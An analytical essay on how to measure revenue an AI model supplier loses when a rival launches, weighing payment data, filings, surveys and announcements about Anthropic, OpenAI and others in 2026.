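No published study seems to properly measure how much revenue a model company loses when a rival launches a better product. A sound study would list every customer who was paying the company the day before the launch, follow all of them for at least a year, and count those who leave as paying zero. It would exclude customers who arrive later, because new sales would hide the losses.

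The study also needs customers who could not use the rival product. As in the comparison suggested for Cursor, these could be companies whose security staff had not yet approved it, or customers in countries where it isn't sold. The figures below are invented.

| Growth in payments to the original supplier | Could use the rival's product | Could not |
|---|---|---|
| Six months before the launch | 30% | 50% |
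| Six months after the launch | 30% | 60% |

Customers who could use the rival's product were already increasing their spending more slowly than the other group before the launch. Based on the second row alone, they ended up paying 1.3 ÷ 1.6 of what they otherwise would have, a loss of 19%. If the earlier gap in growth would have continued without the launch, they would have fallen 13% behind anyway, and the launch cost the supplier only about 6%. The 19% would be much more believable if the two groups had been growing at the same rate beforehand.

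The supplier's revenue from the first group rose 30% in the six months after the launch, so a before-and-after chart would show no damage.

Comparable rival models arrive more than once every two weeks, so the study can't treat one launch as the only event. It should record which rival products each customer could use each month and estimate the products' effects together. This works if customers got access to the products at different times. If two products reached everyone in the same week, no statistical method can separate their effects, and the study should report the combined effect.

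Researchers can also run the same calculation for other dates to see whether the launch stands out. Zhang and colleagues considered using DeepSeek's January 2025 launch of cheap models as a sudden change in relative prices, and repeated the calculation for every eight-week window in their data. All 26 windows gave a similarly strong statistical signal, and DeepSeek's estimate was in the middle of the range. The method was picking up ordinary differences between cheap and expensive models, so they did not attribute the result to the launch.

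The study would need four kinds of data:

- each customer's monthly payments to the supplier and to every rival, for a year before and after the launch
- tokens used and prices paid, to separate lost work from price cuts
- the dates when each customer could first use each product
- contract renewal dates and minimum payments.

The supplier has most of the second and fourth but can't see what its customers pay rivals. A payments company can see those payments but usually doesn't know when a security team approved a product, so the two companies would probably have to combine their records.

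Even then, the result would depend mostly on a few large customers. If 1% of the 10,000 businesses in a study supply 80% of the revenue, those 100 largely determine the estimate of lost revenue. The rival may also affect the comparison group. If the supplier responds to the rival by cutting prices for everyone, customers who can't switch will pay less too, and the study will understate the loss.

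A marketplace or application company could avoid many of these problems by offering a new model to a random half of its customers a month before the rest. The two halves should otherwise differ only by chance. A month is too short to show what happens at annual renewals, but comparing the halves would give a much cleaner estimate of early switching than anything now available.

A simpler test is to compare how often customers cancel. Ramp's *Anthropic's breakout month* found that OpenAI and Anthropic each lost about 4% of their business customers a month around January 2026. It concluded that businesses weren't replacing OpenAI with Anthropic, because more of them would then have cancelled OpenAI. About 79% of Anthropic's customers were also paying OpenAI, which suggests that most had added a second supplier.

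Equal churn doesn't rule out switching. Anthropic's share of businesses rose from 16.7% to 19.5% that month. With 4% churn, it must have added about 3.5 customers per 100 businesses, while OpenAI lost about 1.5. If all the businesses that left OpenAI had gone to Anthropic, they would have made up about two-fifths of Anthropic's new customers. A business that kept a small OpenAI subscription and moved everything else wouldn't count as churn.

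A 4% monthly loss is also fairly high. At that rate, a company would lose about 39% of a starting group of customers in a year.

### Ranking the evidence

The ranking below is for judging whether revenue lasts. The order can change for other purposes. For example, you can learn why a customer left from a survey but not from an audited account.

| Evidence, strongest first | What it covers | Main gaps and biases |
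|---|---|---|
| Audited filings | All of a company's revenue and costs | Arrive late, give totals more than cohorts, and reflect different accounting choices |
| Payment data | What thousands of businesses pay each supplier | Cover one payments company's customers and miss free and bundled products |
| Usage data | Tokens, accounts or active users | Don't measure money, and often over-represent customers who switch easily |
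| Surveys | Stated use, reasons and plans | Depend on who answers and how well they know their company's spending |
| Company announcements | The latest figures | The company chooses the measure and the date |
| Press reports of private figures | Companies that publish little | Readers can't check the source or the definition |

Filings come first because auditors check the annual accounts and companies face legal penalties for misleading investors. But not everything in a filing is audited. Rijo notes that Anthropic's third-quarter statements are unaudited, and measures such as net retention fall outside the financial statements. Anthropic says on the cover of its prospectus that the information is incomplete and may change, and that no regulator has judged its accuracy.

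Even accurate filings can be hard to compare, because Anthropic and OpenAI account differently for sales made through cloud partners. Futurum's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch* estimates that OpenAI counts about 20 cents of each dollar of these sales. Growth rates are safer to compare, unless the share of sales made through partners changes.

### Who is in the payment data

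Ramp's index covers more than 85,000 American businesses and counts card and invoice payments. *AI adoption in 2026* (Benaich, 2026) reports that 55.9% of these businesses paid for AI in September, alongside two very different figures. In a McKinsey survey, nearly nine in ten respondents said their organisations regularly used AI, but more than a third of them worked at organisations with over $1 billion of revenue. The US Census Bureau's nationally representative survey found that 19.8% of businesses had used AI in the two weeks before they responded.

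The three measures have different definitions and dates, so they don't have to agree. But Ramp's customers are clearly not typical of American businesses, although the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) describes the Ramp series as showing that more than half of "all businesses" paid for AI.

Ramp (2026) says it probably undercounts Google, because many businesses get Gemini bundled with office software. It presumably also undercounts Claude and GPT models that companies buy through their Amazon or Microsoft cloud bills. Ramp's data are therefore better for following the same businesses over time than for measuring the whole market.

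Brex's 2025 ranking of software vendors leaves out public companies and those worth more than $30 billion, Garfinkle reports, which excludes OpenAI and Anthropic. It also gives recent months more weight, to avoid rewarding vendors that grew quickly and then collapsed early in the year. Cursor was the only vendor in the data whose revenue from Brex's customers rose every month of 2025. This is good evidence that Claude Code's launch didn't stop Cursor's growth among these customers, but the monthly totals combine spending by old and new customers, which Brex could presumably separate.

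### What the payment data show

Ramp's monthly figures for 2026 show that OpenAI lost its lead to Anthropic in April but did not lose customers overall. Axios' *Anthropic overtakes OpenAI in workplace AI adoption* (2026) reports the April figures, Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis* gives the July figures, and Kharazian gives the October figures.

| Share of Ramp's businesses paying | January | April | July | October |
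|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 19.5% | 34.4% | 43.5% | 44.8% |
| OpenAI | 35.9% | 32.3% | 39.7% | 40.6% |

OpenAI had more customers in this sample in October than before Anthropic overtook it. However, both companies' shares rose by seven or eight percentage points between April and June and have grown slowly since. Such a large simultaneous rise could partly reflect a change in Ramp's sample or method.

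These shares count customers, not dollars. The Decoder's *Anthropic overtakes OpenAI in B2B adoption for the first time* opens by saying that Anthropic "now sells more" AI to businesses, then explains that the index doesn't measure how much they spend.

Ramp's spending figures look weaker than the customer counts. In October, spending on tokens rose 2.1% at OpenAI and 0.5% at Anthropic, while the average price per token fell 21% in a month. If that price change applied to both companies, their customers used over 25% more tokens for almost the same money.

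This is hard to reconcile with Sacra's run-rate estimate for October, which implies that Anthropic had grown about 7% a month since July. Anthropic may be growing faster among very large or foreign customers whom Ramp doesn't cover, or one of the figures may be wrong. Anthropic's fourth-quarter accounts should help settle this.

Monthly payment data can also cause false alarms. Ramp reported that AI spending per employee at the top 1% of firms fell 9.7% in August, from $7,976 to $7,205 a month. It had first put July's figure at about $7,400, then raised it when late transactions arrived. Measured from that first estimate, the fall was under 3%, and late transactions could have raised August's figure too. By October, spending had reached $10,200. The top 1% is a small group, so a few companies can move its median a lot, up or down.

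Payment data are more useful for showing how businesses respond to a better but more expensive model. Ramp called Anthropic's Fable 5 the best-performing model on the market. After a month, it made up only 6% of the tokens that businesses bought from Anthropic and 11.4% of their spending on its models. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which cost half as much, made up 25% of the tokens they bought from OpenAI. The sample leans towards technology companies, so Ramp thinks Fable's real share was even lower. The data cover only a month, but they suggest that a rival with the best model can't count on taking revenue quickly if its price is high.

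SpaceXAI, a third competitor, is also growing. In October, 6.3% of Ramp's businesses paid for it, up 2.2 percentage points in a month. Kharazian expects it to put more pressure on OpenAI's and Anthropic's prices. In *Spring 2026's top 25 fastest-growing software vendors*, Marwaha (2026) sees much of the value going to companies that route customers' requests between models. Ramp found that only 3.6% of businesses used such platforms by August, so they are growing from a small base.

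### Usage, surveys and announcements

Usage data are most convincing when they agree with payment data. Okta, which counts business accounts and log-ins, found that Anthropic passed OpenAI in accounts in March 2026 and in monthly active users in April. Ramp's payment data also show Anthropic passing OpenAI in April. Okta and Ramp have different customers and measure different things, so the change is unlikely to be an artifact of one sample.

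Heavy usage doesn't always mean customers value a product. Amazon shut down an internal ranking of employees' token use after some of them ran throwaway tasks to raise their rank, according to Axios. A supplier's token count and revenue would have included those tasks until Amazon noticed.

Surveys can reach large companies that rarely use Ramp or Brex. In a16z's *Leaders, gainers and unexpected winners in the enterprise AI arms race*, 44% of large companies said they used Anthropic's models in production, and OpenAI received about 56% of respondents' spending on models. a16z checked the survey against a panel of about 1,000 medium and large companies and found similar adoption rates. But respondents may know which models their company uses without knowing how much it spends on each.

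Company announcements are current, and the run rates Anthropic announced mostly matched its later accounts. But announcements rank low as evidence because a company can stop announcing a measure when it worsens, and outsiders may not learn why for months.

Press reports about private companies are sometimes just as accurate. Augment's compilation of press figures had Anthropic earning $4.8 billion in the first quarter of 2026 and projecting $10.9 billion for the second. The prospectus gave $4.73 billion and $11.56 billion. Reporters seem to be accurate about a single total that many investors have seen. They can be much less reliable about who the customers are, as the claim about Cursor and GitHub Copilot shows, and few leaks cover how long those customers stay.
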